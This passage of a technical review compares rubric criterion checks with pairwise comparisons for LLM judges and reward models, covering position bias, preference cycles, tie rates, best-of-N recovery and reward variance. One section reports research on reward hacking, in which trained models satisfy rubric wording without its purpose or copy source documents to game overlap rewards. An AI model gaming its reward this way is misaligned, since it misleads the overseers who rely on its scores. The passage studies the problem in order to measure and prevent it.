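One remedy, PREPAIR, has the judge analyze each response without seeing the other and then use both analyses to pick the better one. On the adversarial pairs, this raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy from 68.0% to 78.1%. When the judge wrote the same kind of analyses with both responses in view, it reached only 68.7%, so the benefit came from separating the responses rather than from the extra writing. PREPAIR requires an additional call for each response, although a judge can reuse the analysis when the response appears in other pairs. On ordinary pairs, PREPAIR lowered the accuracy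 of GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4 by about 3 points.

### How far the result applies to criterion checks

Both studies tested overall scores, not criterion checks. The result probably carries over best to criteria unrelated to tone. For example, a 40-word notice rewritten to sound more confident still exceeds a 30-word limit if its length stays the same. The formatting experiment came close to testing this, because the judges were told to consider each formatting rule in turn before giving a score.

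Criteria that call for judgment may offer less protection. If a criterion is that a notice must explain the interruption adequately, an assertive sentence with no explanation might pass. The halo effect seen in the essay-scoring judges may also affect criterion checks. Checking one criterion per call wouldn't necessarily remove it, since the judge still sees the whole response.

Some biases affect both formats. In *Fairness or Fluency?*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) had seven judges compare a correct and an incorrect answer to the same question, one in English and the other in another language. Most of the judges tended to prefer the English answer, particularly when the question was in English. Earlier work they cite found that judges scoring texts one at a time also give lower scores to those in less widely used languages. Text inside an answer can also manipulate a judge. *AI Article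 Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) lists this weakness among the concerns about AI reviewers.

### Order effects and preference cycles

Order effects can be large. Tripathi and colleagues excluded GPT models from their experiments partly because the models so strongly favored one position. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) avoids the problem by scoring each response in its own prompt.

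Position also matters when a judge ranks three responses. Tripathi and colleagues had two Llama 3 models rank A, B and C, then replaced C with D and repeated the ranking. The replacement should not affect the order of A and B. When C and D were listed last, that order reversed in 10.5% of cases for the smaller model and 7.1% for the larger one. When they were listed first, it reversed in 17.0% and 13.5% of cases. Because the models ranked three responses, these results don't show how often a verdict on two responses reverses when they swap positions.

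In a preference cycle, a judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. The same two models gave inconsistent preferences of this kind in 10.8% and 7.6% of cases, including those where A merely failed to beat C. A scalar reward model trained on all three verdicts in a cycle must get at least one wrong, because no set of scores can put A above B, B above C and C above A.

Random errors alone could explain rates like these. Suppose a judge has a consistent underlying order, and each verdict matches it independently with probability $p$. A cycle occurs if the judge gets both neighboring pairs right and the outer pair wrong, or the other way around:

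$$P(\text{cycle})=p^2(1-p)+(1-p)^2p=p(1-p)$$

This gives 10.6% for $p=0.88$ and 7.4% for $p=0.92$, close to the measured rates. A judge guessing at random would produce cycles 25% of the time.

A cycle can also arise without any error. Suppose three water notices rank, from best to worst, A, B, C for clarity; B, C, A for politeness; and C, A, B for detail. A judge that prefers whichever notice is better on more of these qualities picks A over B, B over C and C over A. Rubric scores can't produce a cycle, because each response has one total that doesn't depend on the others.

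### Meeting the criteria without serving their purpose

Rubrics have a different weakness, because a response can satisfy a rubric's wording but not its purpose. The language model can learn to write such responses in training. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) studied this with criterion checks in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained the small model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and scientific questions, using either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger gpt-oss-120b as the training judge. Three leading models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then checked the same responses against the same rubrics.

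Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met and calculated the share that all three reference judges rejected:

$$E(t)=\frac{\sum w\,N_t\,J_t}{\sum w\,N_t}$$

The sums run over all criteria, and $w$ is a criterion's weight. $N_t$ is 1 if the training judge marks the criterion "met" at step $t$ but did not at the previous measurement, and $J_t$ is 1 if all three reference judges reject it.

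With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With gpt-oss-120b, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science. A rising share alone isn't conclusive, because genuine improvements may run out while the judge keeps making random errors. But GPT-4o-mini's scores kept rising sharply after the reference judges' scores had leveled off. On HealthBench, the medical model trained with GPT-4o-mini also lost a quarter of its earlier gain by step 450, while the one trained with gpt-oss-120b was still improving.

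The wrongly credited criteria fell into three groups of roughly equal size. The water notice can illustrate each of them:

| Judge's error | Share of cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts part of a criterion | 36.0% | "Gives the day and the hours" passes with only the day |
| Treats something implied as stated | 34.6% | "Advises storing water" passes because the notice says the taps will be dry |
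| Accepts something related but different | 29.4% | "Advises storing water" passes because the notice says to "be prepared" |

GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as gpt-oss-120b, the stronger judge, but the proportions were nearly the same.

It also can't correct a rubric that omits something important. In the medical run with gpt-oss-120b, the three reference judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but when they compared the responses without it, they preferred the original model on 78.4%. On scales from 1 to 7, they rated the trained model's responses 1.07 points higher for completeness but 0.85 lower for factual correctness, 1.10 lower for relevance and 2.91 lower for conciseness.

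A likely reason is that 90.2% of the weight in these rubrics rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact or a disclaimer. Only 8.6% went to avoiding faults or to verified correctness. A water notice that met all five criteria would keep the same rubric score if it falsely added that the water will be unsafe for a week.

Mahmoud and colleagues treat this as suggestive, since they didn't retrain the model with different weights. The comparisons without a rubric are also an imperfect standard, because asking judges to rate conciseness may have made them penalize length more. Still, language models usually favor longer responses, and here they preferred the shorter ones.

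A simpler reward can fail in the same way. Nagori (2026), in *Scrutinizing the Scrutinizer*, trained models to answer questions from retrieved documents, using word-overlap measures in place of a judge's criteria. The models learned to copy the documents. A judge checking faithfulness to the source would rate copied text highly, but the trained models answered only 21% of a set of biomedical questions correctly, compared with 51% for the original model. A penalty for formatting faults, a common safeguard against gaming, increased the copying.

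*Rubric Dropout* (2026) tries to prevent gaming by leaving out a random selection of criteria at each training step, so the rubric varies during training. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead repairs the rubric before training starts. It also notes that learned reward models have the same problem. If training against one goes too far, scores from a more trusted reward model fall.

### Experts' own writing against a model's

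In one test, judges in both formats preferred a language model's writing to experts' writing. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) removed a section, such as the introduction, from a published academic paper and had Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.6 write a replacement of similar length. The same two models then judged the replacement against the original. *Aligning Autoresearch* describes the study in full, and Meta presented it in a September 2026 blog post.

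When the judges compared the two versions without a rubric, in both orders, they preferred the model's section in 63.5% to 84.6% of cases, depending on which model wrote and which judged. When they scored the sections with a rubric written for each paper, the model's section won every time. These rubrics, also written by a language model, mostly listed claims, methods and results from the paper, so a section that summarized the whole paper scored well, and an author lost points for leaving material to other sections.

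The test assumes that the original section is better. That is plausible for published papers, but expert authorship doesn't guarantee it. King and Worthington found that AI reviews of journal articles were better than reviews by well-paid experts on every measure they could construct.

*LitReview Arena* (2026) provides more direct evidence that judges can undervalue human writing, because experts ranked the literature review drafts. The experts placed the human drafts first, but an automated judge gave them an Elo rating of 310 for overall usefulness, compared with 2,490 for drafts by GPT-5.2. The judge agreed moderately well with the experts on how fully the drafts covered the literature, so its preference for model writing came from something other than its assessment of coverage.

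The Meta researchers then revised the instructions for writing rubrics until the experts' sections scored higher. On five papers not used for the revisions, the average human score minus the average model score went from −4.2 to +2.76. The new rubrics reward including only what belongs in the section. A rubric can therefore favor either version, depending on what it rewards. The result also depends on the judge, since Qwen3.5-27B still scored model-written stories and Wikipedia sections above human ones with rubrics revised in this way.

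Because the revision was meant to make human writing win, the new rubrics might partly measure who wrote a section instead of how good it is. To see whether they improve writing, the researchers trained Qwen3.5-27B with them and compared its work blind with the untrained version's. They preferred the trained model 16 to 2 on sections of their own papers and 19 to 1 on stories. Novaknown's *A Potential Solution to AI Slop* (2026) points out that these 38 judgments are all the human evidence for Meta's claim to have solved the problem. The judgments suggest that the new criteria capture something readers value, but they don't show that the original sections were better than the replacements.

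## How finely does each format separate responses to one prompt?

A tie between two scores is correct when the responses are equally good, as in the formatting experiment by Tripathi and colleagues. A coarse score also produces many incorrect ties, where one response is better than the other.

Five yes-or-no criteria with equal weights allow only six scores, from 0/5 to 5/5. Suppose every response meets each criterion with the same probability $p$, independently of the others. Two responses tie if both meet the same number $k$ of the $n$ criteria:

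$$P(\text{tie})=\sum_{k=0}^{n}\left[\binom{n}{k}p^k(1-p)^{n-k}\right]^2$$

| Chance of meeting each criterion | Ties with five criteria | Ties with ten criteria |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 18% |
| 75% | 29% | 21% |
| 90% | 46% | 31% |
| 95% | 64% | 46% |

A fixed rubric separates responses less well as they improve. When each response has a 90% chance of meeting each of five criteria, an average of 4.7 responses out of eight meet all five, so best-of-8 selection mostly picks at random among responses with perfect scores.

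Unequal weights reduce ties mainly when responses still have faults. Tripling the weight of one of the five criteria lowers the tie rate from 29% to 21% when responses meet each criterion 75% of the time, but only from 46% to 43% when they meet each one 90% of the time. In the 90% case, both responses meet all five criteria in 35% of pairs, and no weights can separate them.

The table also assumes that all criteria are equally hard. If every response meets three of the five and has a 37.5% chance of meeting each of the other two, the average is still 75%, but 39% of pairs tie because responses can differ on only two criteria. The judge's mistakes can also create ties. In the earlier calculation, a judge with 90% accuracy gave equal scores to 26% of pairs that differed on one criterion.

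### Tie rates in practice

*RUBRIC-ARROW* (Jiang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) counts how often yes-or-no checks produce ties on instruction-following pairs where one response is labeled as better, so every tie is a missed difference. The checks tied on 140 of 488 pairs from InfoBench (29%) and 115 of 444 pairs from the *Agentic Reward Modeling* version of IFBench (26%).

Ties may also explain some very low scores for rubric judges. Jiang and colleagues tested a pipeline in which GPT-4.1-mini wrote the rubrics and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite applied them. The pipeline averaged 71.3% on ten test sets when it compared responses and 42.1% when it scored them separately. On PPE's instruction-following pairs, separate scoring reached 26.4%, far below the 50% expected from guessing, which suggests that ties counted as errors. With Qwen3-8B in both roles, the averages were much closer, at 58.9% and 57.3%.

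Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric*, compared scores within groups of eight responses to the same prompt during training. All eight scores were identical in 24.5% of 32,653 groups. Every response scored at least 0.8 in 95.5% of these tied groups, so most ties came from rubrics that had become too easy. The judge used the rubric to give each response one overall score rather than adding up separate checks. Some ties may be correct, since a model can write eight responses of the same quality.

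Tests of AI agents also produce many ties. *Offline Preference-Based Trajectory Evaluation* (Diaz, 2026) found that two agents tied on about 75% of tasks when only success or failure was measured, and on about 50% when partial progress counted.

### Agreement across prompts and choice within a prompt

Overall scores don't necessarily produce fewer ties than a short rubric, even though they have far more possible values. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 score responses to 5,000 Chatbot Arena prompts on a scale from 0 to 100. Each prompt had four responses from Llama models of similar quality. GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores, and 67% of pairs of responses to the same prompt tied.

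Landesberg took reference scores from an earlier data release as given, described them as proxies for true quality, and compared GPT-5's scores with them. Across all responses, the two sets of scores correlated at 0.47, which many developers would accept. Yet GPT-5 picked the best of the four responses to a prompt only 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

Landesberg's main measure, recovery, is the share of the possible gain from best-of-N selection that a judge achieves:

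$$\text{recovery}=\frac{\bar O_{\text{judge}}-\bar O_{\text{random}}}{\bar O_{\text{best}}-\bar O_{\text{random}}}$$

Here $\bar O$ is the average reference score, calculated separately for the judge's picks, random picks and the best available responses. A recovery of 0% is no better than picking at random, and 100% is perfect. GPT-5's recovery was 21.0%. Suppose four water notices have reference scores of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. A random pick averages 0.74, so a perfect judge gains 0.16, while a judge that ties all four gains nothing.

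A judge's scores can correlate moderately with reference scores even if the judge is poor at choosing between responses to the same prompt, because some prompts get better responses than others. Suppose a judge gives 90 to every response to an easy prompt and 60 to every response to a hard one. If the reference scores also average higher on the easy prompt, the correlation may be high, even though the judge's scores don't distinguish between responses to the same prompt.

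To separate the two abilities, Landesberg subtracted each prompt's average from its scores. The correlation between what remains is the within-prompt correlation, and it was only 0.27. The overall correlation $r$ combines this figure, $r_w$, with the correlation between the prompt averages, $r_b$:

$$r=r_b\sqrt{B_S B_O}+r_w\sqrt{W_S W_O}$$

$B_S$ and $B_O$ are the shares of variance in the judge's scores and the reference scores that come from differences between prompts, and $W_S$ and $W_O$ are the shares that come from differences between responses to the same prompt. The between-prompt shares were 74% for GPT-5's scores and 81% for the reference scores. The within-prompt term is therefore 0.27 × √(0.26 × 0.19), or 0.06. The other 0.41 of the 0.47 comes from agreement about which prompts get good responses, which doesn't help in choosing among four responses to one prompt.

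Five other judges, tested on 500 of the prompts, showed the same gap to different degrees:

| Judge | Overall correlation | Within-prompt correlation | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

Rescaling the scores doesn't help. Landesberg fitted an increasing curve from each judge's scores to the reference scores, which raised the overall correlation by about 23% on average. Recovery barely changed, because an increasing curve can't reorder responses or separate two that have the same score.

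Easy cases can also hide the weakness. When Landesberg added a deliberately bad response to each prompt, GPT-5's overall correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82 and its recovery from 21.0% to 67.2%, even though its ability to separate the four similar responses hadn't changed.

The result doesn't depend entirely on the reference scores. On 512 math prompts from PPE, where each answer is either correct or incorrect, recovery was 30%. The correlations were closer together on these prompts (0.38 overall and 0.30 within prompts) because most of the variation in correctness was between answers to the same prompt.

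### What direct comparison recovers

If GPT-5 ties responses because it can't tell them apart, comparing them directly shouldn't help much. Landesberg tested this on 7,000 pairs by comparing GPT-5's separate scores with its direct choices of A, B or a tie.

| Measure | Separate scores | Direct comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Ties | 59.8% | 3.9% |
| Correct when not tied | 75.2% | 81.1% |
| Correct, with half credit for ties | 60.5% | 80.6% |
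| Recovery | 21.1% | 61.2% |

Most of the gain came from breaking ties. In 3,662 pairs, the separate scores tied although the reference scores differed. When GPT-5 compared the responses directly, it picked a winner in 97.9% of these pairs, and 78.5% of its choices were right. It could evidently detect differences that its separate scores didn't reflect. Its accuracy in comparisons was 66.3% when the reference scores were close and 94.1% when they were far apart.

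The recovery figures in both columns are somewhat inflated because 500 of the pairs include a deliberately bad response. Choosing between two responses is also easier than choosing among four.

The evidence is mixed for prompts with four responses. When Landesberg combined the available comparisons on 3,741 prompts, recovery was 51.3%, against 20.7% with separate scores, but almost none of these prompts had all six possible comparisons. In a stricter test with all six, comparisons did worse than separate scores. GPT-4.1-mini's recovery was 12.3% with comparisons and 26.2% with separate scores on 100 prompts, and GPT-5's was 68.6% with comparisons and 79.8% with separate scores on 40 prompts. The comparisons also used more than twice as many tokens.

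These samples are small, and GPT-5's 79.8% is too far above its 21.0% in the main test for the number of prompts to be the only difference between the two experiments. The stricter test is still a reason for developers to check best-of-N selection directly rather than assume that better pairwise verdicts will improve it.

### What would differ for rubric scores

Landesberg tested overall scores, so the 67% tie rate doesn't carry over to rubric scores. GPT-5 used about a fifth of the 101 available scores, so its ties reflect how it used the scale. A rubric's ties depend on the number of criteria, their weights and how often responses meet them, all of which the rubric's author can influence. Jiang and colleagues measured tie rates of 26% and 29%, much lower than GPT-5's, but on different responses that may have been easier to separate.

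Direct comparison should therefore add less when the alternative is a detailed rubric. In the web-page study by Li and colleagues, using a rubric of about 30 requirements removed nearly two thirds of direct comparison's advantage. Ties probably explain little of the rest. If pages met each of 30 equally weighted requirements 75% of the time, only about 12% of pairs would tie, and the study's unequal weights would break many of those ties.

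A judge can also agree well with criterion labels across prompts without being able to distinguish between responses to the same prompt. Suppose responses meet half of all criteria 95% of the time and the other half 20% of the time. A judge that recognizes which criteria are easy could answer "met" to those and "not met" to the rest without reading any response. It would be right on 87.5% of checks, with a balanced accuracy of 0.88, but would give every response to a prompt the same score. Testers can detect this by measuring accuracy separately for each criterion, across several responses to the same prompt.

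### What a comparison leaves out

A single pairwise verdict doesn't show how much better one response is than the other. If A beats B, their rubric scores could be 1.0 and 0.2, or 0.6 and 0.4. Repeated comparisons by different people or models give some indication of the size of the difference, because a larger one produces more consistent verdicts.

A pairwise ranking also doesn't show whether either response is good enough to use. A notice that gives the wrong day can win against one that gives no day at all. Someone deciding whether to send the notice needs to know how good it is on its own, and a rubric score gives at least some idea of that.

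For the same reason, comparison scores from different prompts aren't on the same scale. The best water notice and the best poem can have the same Bradley-Terry score without being equally good. In Landesberg's data, 81% of the variation in reference scores is between prompts, and comparing responses only within prompts discards it. Losing this information doesn't matter for best-of-N selection, but it does matter for finding prompts that a language model handles badly.

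Forced choices also hide ties. *Judging the Judges* (2026) instructs its judge, "You MUST pick exactly one, even if both are similar." If two notices meet the same criteria equally well, the label still marks one as better, and a reward model trained on that label learns a preference with no basis. Allowing ties may not be enough. GPT-5 called a tie in only 3.9% of Landesberg's 7,000 pairs, while 16.1% of pairs in the main test had equal reference scores, though the two sets of pairs were different.

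### Probabilities in place of yes or no

Jiang and colleagues replace each yes-or-no result with a margin, the judge's probability for "true" minus its probability for "false". Suppose two notices both pass the check for a polite tone, but the judge gives "true" a probability of 95% for one and 60% for the other. Their margins are 0.90 and 0.20, so they no longer tie on that criterion. The overall score is still a weighted average, now taken over the margins.

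The table shows how this changed the verdicts on the two sets of pairs. The accuracy figures in the last two rows follow from the counts.

| Result | InfoBench | IFBench |
|---|---|---|
| Ties resolved correctly | 98 of 140 | 68 of 115 |
| Correct verdicts kept | 305 of 312 | 234 of 255 |
| Wrong verdicts corrected | 5 of 36 | 13 of 74 |
| Accuracy of yes-or-no checks, half credit for ties | 78% | 70% |
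| Accuracy of probabilities | 84% | 71% |

Jiang and colleagues compare these results with random probabilities, which resolved 63 of the InfoBench ties and 67 of the IFBench ties correctly but overturned about half of the correct verdicts. They conclude that the judge's confidence is informative. But that control is too weak, because a developer who wanted to break ties at random would leave the other verdicts alone. The fourth row shows the average accuracy from breaking only the ties at random. Compared with that baseline, the judge's probabilities clearly improve accuracy on InfoBench but barely improve it on IFBench.

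A probability also measures the judge's confidence, which may differ from the degree of quality. A judge can be 99% sure that a barely polite notice is polite. Near-continuous scores can also still produce ties. Xie and colleagues report 287 exact ties from one of their small judges on PointRubric pairs that GPT-4o had scored differently, but none on a set of science questions.

### Criteria of rising difficulty

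Another remedy is to add criteria that only the better responses meet. These can lower the tie rate and keep it low for longer as responses improve. But five equally weighted criteria still allow only six scores, so at least one pair in six ties even if responses are spread evenly across those scores.

*RuACT* (2026) starts from criteria that every response in a group meets. Given only the prompt and the original criterion, a language model proposes finer versions. For "advises storing water", these might include saying how much to store and when to do it. *RuACT* keeps up to three that some responses meet and others don't, and divides the original criterion's weight among them.

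This selection rule can also favor criteria that the judge applies inconsistently. If all eight responses meet a new criterion and the judge is right on 90% of checks, there is a 57% chance that it wrongly fails at least one, which would make the criterion seem to separate the responses.

In *RARE*, Tian, Xu and colleagues (2026) replace such criteria after a language model has compared the responses. Their criteria award graded points instead of a yes or no. In one case, eight video scripts all earned full credit for including the requested elements. The replacement criterion was whether the ending explained the earlier clues. One script earned full credit, while another earned none because it explained its ghost as a fear of failure and left the supernatural events unexplained.

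In 78.2% of 3,336 such revisions, the new criteria, which deducted points for an observed flaw, gave the same eight scripts different scores. The figure was 67.5% in a separate training run with criteria that rewarded a desired quality. The improvement didn't always last into the second round of training, where 24.5% of the 846 flaw-based criteria that Tian and colleagues followed gave all eight new scripts full credit.

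Difficulty can also affect how much each criterion counts. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* estimates how difficult each criterion is and how sharply it separates better responses from worse ones. Item response theory comes from educational testing, where it places test-takers on one scale according to their answers to shared questions.

### Putting comparisons on a common scale

In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*, Schmidt, Crisostomi and colleagues (2026) use the same theory to combine the two formats when ranking documents for a search query. A language model first scores documents relative to one another in groups of ten. Schmidt and colleagues keep only the differences between these scores and fit a Bradley-Terry model to them, which gives a fine ordering within each query. The language model then checks every document against five yes-or-no criteria that are the same for all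 queries.

If document $i$ has a comparison score of $\hat\theta_i$ for query $j$, the probability that it meets criterion $c$ is

$$P(\text{met})=\sigma\left(\gamma_c\,(\tau_j\hat\theta_i+\alpha_j-\beta_c)\right)$$

where $\beta_c$ is the criterion's difficulty and $\gamma_c$ is how sharply it separates documents. Both are the same for every query. The other two values belong to the query: $\alpha_j$ shifts its scores up or down, and $\tau_j$ stretches or compresses them. The calibrated score is $\tau_j\hat\theta_i+\alpha_j$. A document whose calibrated score equals a criterion's difficulty has a 50% chance of meeting it, whatever the query. The last column applies the formula to a document with a score of 0.71.

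| Criterion | Difficulty | Chance of meeting it |
|---|---|---|
| On the query's topic | −2.57 | 98% |
| Contains specific, useful information | −2.00 | 95% |
| Discusses the particular thing or detail in the query | −0.25 | 71% |
| Answers the question directly | 0.71 | 50% |
| Treats the topic in depth | 4.12 | 9% |

Since $\tau_j$ is always positive, calibration never changes the order of documents within a query, only how they compare with documents for other queries. To test the effect across queries, Schmidt and colleagues collected 7,080 grades from 46 paid annotators who saw neither the scores nor the existing labels. The correlation between a query's average score and its average human grade rose from 0.538 before calibration to 0.795 after it. The annotators' questions resembled the criteria by design, which probably helped.

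The comparisons still add information that the criteria can't. When Schmidt and colleagues ranked documents only by the share of criteria met, many tied. Judges from three other model families, who didn't know which method produced each list, preferred the combined method's top ten in 80.6% to 98.8% of the queries where they had a preference. The criteria also need to cover a range of difficulty. In tests of fifteen other rubrics, clear differences between ranking systems reversed only when the rubric ignored the query or put all its criteria at one end of the scale.

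Schmidt and colleagues suggest that the method could calibrate comparisons of language-model responses and supply rewards for training, but they tested it only on document ranking. Applying it to reward models would require criteria that make sense for every prompt, because the shared criteria link one prompt's scores to another's. A criterion such as "Answers the question directly" could serve for many prompts, but a rubric written for a single prompt can't provide that link, because it contains criteria such as "Advises storing water" that apply only to that prompt.

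## Which score predicts how useful a reward model will be?

A reward model has two main uses, and they require different things of it. Best-of-N selection only requires it to find the top response, but in reinforcement learning its scores for all the responses matter. For example, in group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common training method, the language model writes a group of responses to each prompt, and training makes those that score above the group's average more likely and the rest less likely.

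Pairwise accuracy can mislead about both uses. Suppose one reward model ranks the best of eight water notices first but reverses the order of the other seven. It gets only 7 of the 28 pairs right, yet it always selects the best notice. Another model that orders those seven correctly but puts the best notice last gets 21 pairs right and never selects the best notice.

### Predicting best-of-N selection

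Wen and colleagues tested how well judges' scores on instruction-following test sets predict their ability to select good responses. They collected 300 new prompts from a chat service, and for each prompt one of 16 language models wrote eight responses. Annotators marked every response against a checklist of constraints, as they had for IF-RewardBench. Fifteen judges then selected one response to each prompt. Twelve of the judges were general models, which selected once using criterion checks and once using pairwise comparisons. The other three were scalar reward models, which selected using their own scores.

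Without the checklist, the judges selected responses that met between 79.6% of the constraints (Llama-3.1-8B) and 85.7% (GPT-5-mini). Fifteen judges make 105 pairs, and the published scores show how many of these pairs each test set puts in the same order as the selection results:

| Test set | Pairs of judges in the same order |
|---|---|
| IF-RewardBench, comparisons | 96 of 105 |
| LLMBar, adversarial pairs | 85 of 105 |
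| *RewardBench 2*, instruction following | 84 of 105 |
| *Agentic Reward Modeling* pairs | 83 of 105 |

All four predict selection fairly well. IF-RewardBench probably does best partly because the same procedure produced its labels and the labels for the new prompts. Many judges differ by less than one percentage point, so with 300 prompts some of their ranking is noise.

Accuracy on criterion checks predicts selection too. F1 on "not met" put 60 of the 66 pairs of general models in the same order as their selections based on checks did, and F1 on "met" put 57 in the same order.

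Criterion checks ranked responses better than comparisons did on IF-RewardBench, but here most judges selected slightly better responses by comparing them. Ties for first place are one likely reason. When several responses shared the top score, Wen and colleagues used the average quality of those responses, so a judge got no credit for a difference its checks had missed.

A controlled comparison shows that a popular test set can favor the wrong model. In *PaTaRM*, Jian, Ruan and colleagues (2025) trained scalar models and generative judges on the same preference data. The generative judges write criteria for each prompt but give one overall score instead of checking each criterion separately. The table shows results for the 8-billion-parameter models. The last two columns give win rates on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, for responses selected from eight candidates.

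| Reward model | RewardBench | RM-Bench | Candidates from GPT-4o-mini | Candidates from Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar | 86.3% | 70.3% | 59.9% | 14.7% |
| Generative, with criteria | 84.3% | 78.7% | 59.9% | 20.0% |
| Random selection | not applicable | not applicable | 57.9% | 14.2% |

The scalar model scores higher on RewardBench, but RM-Bench correctly ranks the generative model higher. The generative model selected better responses in 18 of 20 comparisons across two model sizes, two sources of candidates and five measures. Many of the differences were small, especially with candidates from GPT-4o-mini.

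To test PPE, Frick and colleagues trained language models with several reward models and had Chatbot Arena users vote on the responses. The reward models' accuracy on PPE's human votes predicted the outcome better than their RewardBench scores did. *RewardBench 2* found that its scores correlated strongly with performance in best-of-N selection but less strongly with performance after reinforcement learning. Training with a high-scoring reward model could still produce a poor language model if the two came from different model families.

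### Why an accurate reward model can teach slowly

Training depends on the size of the differences between scores, which pairwise accuracy ignores. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, measure these differences by reward variance. For a prompt $x$ and a reward $r$, it equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two responses $y$ and $y'$ that the language model is likely to write:

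$$\mathrm{Var}(r)=\frac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y'}\left[\left(r(x,y)-r(x,y')\right)^2\right]$$

They prove that low variance makes training slow, however accurate the reward model is. The time $t$ needed to raise the true reward by a fixed amount is at least

$$t\ \ge\ c\,\left(\mathbb{E}_x\left[\mathrm{Var}(r)\right]\right)^{-1/3}$$

where the average is over the training prompts at the start of training, and $c$ depends on the language model, the training settings and the size of the improvement. If the variance is 1,000 times smaller, the minimum time is 10 times longer.

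Suppose a language model is equally likely to write any of four notices. One reward model scores them 0.80, 0.79, 0.78 and 0.77, from best to worst. Another scores them 0.9, 0.7, 0.2 and 0.4, reversing the last two. The first orders all six pairs correctly and the second only five, but the second model's scores have 580 times the variance. The minimum training time is therefore about eight times longer with the first model.

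Multiplying all of a reward model's scores by ten would raise their variance a hundredfold, so Razin and colleagues put reward models on a common scale before comparing them. The common scale doesn't help when a reward model's scores differ mainly between prompts, as GPT-5's did in Landesberg's study.

Razin and colleagues also prove that a perfectly accurate reward model can train a language model arbitrarily more slowly than one that orders almost every pair wrongly. The inaccurate model can still work if, for example, it scores one good response far above the rest, even if it reverses the order of all the others. This proof uses a simplified language model that learns the probability of each whole response separately. Their experiments with language models of up to 8 billion parameters support the theory. In some cases, a substitute reward with higher variance even trained the model better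 than the true reward did.

Variance also depends on which responses the language model writes. A reward model may give clearly different scores to the varied drafts of a weak model but nearly equal scores to the drafts of a strong one. Its variance on a fixed test set therefore can't show how quickly another model will improve when trained with it.

Rubric scores lose variance as responses improve. If a response meets each of $n$ equally weighted criteria independently with probability $p$, the variance is

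$$\mathrm{Var}(r)=\frac{p(1-p)}{n}$$

With five criteria, the variance of the reward falls from 0.05 when responses meet each criterion half the time to 0.0095 when they meet it 95% of the time. The minimum training time for a given further gain is then about 1.7 times as long, even if every check is correct.

*Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026) describes the same problem in training with automatically checked answers, where most prompts are too easy or too hard to produce much variance. It allocates more of the sampling budget to the informative prompts. *ReDit* (2025) instead adds random noise to coarse rewards and reports faster training. But more variance doesn't guarantee faster learning, because noise contains no information about which response is better and the theorem gives only a minimum time.

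### When a wrong score does no harm

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, tested how well pairwise accuracy predicts training results. They trained four small language models with each of 13 reward models and used another reward model as the standard for quality. The correlation between accuracy and improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. The trends were similar when they measured accuracy on *RewardBench 2*.

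One problem is that accuracy counts every wrong order equally. Suppose a reward model gives a good notice 0.2 and a bad one 0.3, while the language model's responses average 0.5. Training generally makes both notices less likely, so their order hardly matters. Shang and colleagues therefore adjust the measure to count an error only if the bad response also scores above the average. The adjusted measure usually predicted improvement better, but its correlation with improvement didn't reach 0.4. A reward model supplied the standard, so the experiment doesn't show how well either measure predicts human judgments.

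Their theory also raises a concern about rubric scores, which give partial credit. In the simplest case, where learning about one response doesn't affect the others, the push toward a response $y$ is

$$\pi(y)\left[r(y)-\bar r\right]$$

where $\pi(y)$ is its current probability and $\bar r$ is the average reward. Suppose a prompt has two constraints. The language model meets both 1% of the time and only the easier one 50% of the time. To keep the arithmetic simple, treat each outcome as a single response.

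| Reward | Average reward | Push toward meeting one constraint | Push toward meeting both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half credit per constraint | 0.26 | 0.12 | 0.0074 |
| Credit only for meeting both | 0.01 | −0.005 | 0.0099 |

With half credit, training pushes 16 times as hard toward the partly compliant response, and the language model may get stuck there. Shang and colleagues observed this when they trained Qwen3-1.7B on prompts with two constraints that a script could check. When one constraint was much easier at the start, half credit could teach the model only that one, while giving credit only for full compliance taught both. When the constraints were about equally hard, both methods usually worked. In some cases, though, only partial credit led to learning.

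### Training with rubric scores

Two papers from 2025 helped establish rubric scores as training rewards. *Rubrics as Rewards*, by Gunjal and colleagues, gives each prompt its own weighted rubric, which a judge can apply criterion by criterion or use to give one overall score. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models*, by Viswanathan and colleagues, bases its checklists on the ways sample responses failed, then scores each response item by item.

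Xie and colleagues tested whether small models can do this scoring. Their PointRubric test set has 1,042 prompts, each with six criteria and four responses, and GPT-4o supplied all 25,008 labels. They compared generative judges with two other ways of getting a verdict from the same model. One compares the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". The other uses a probe, a small classifier trained on GPT-4o's labels to predict the verdict from the model's internal state.

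Under the test set's weighting, the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model got 51.8% of checks right as a generative judge, 76.6% with answer probabilities and 87.5% with a probe. The 8-billion-parameter model scored 88.8%, 90.7% and 91.4% with the same three methods. Training the smaller model to write verdicts raised its generative score to 90.2%, so its main weakness may have been expressing its judgment.

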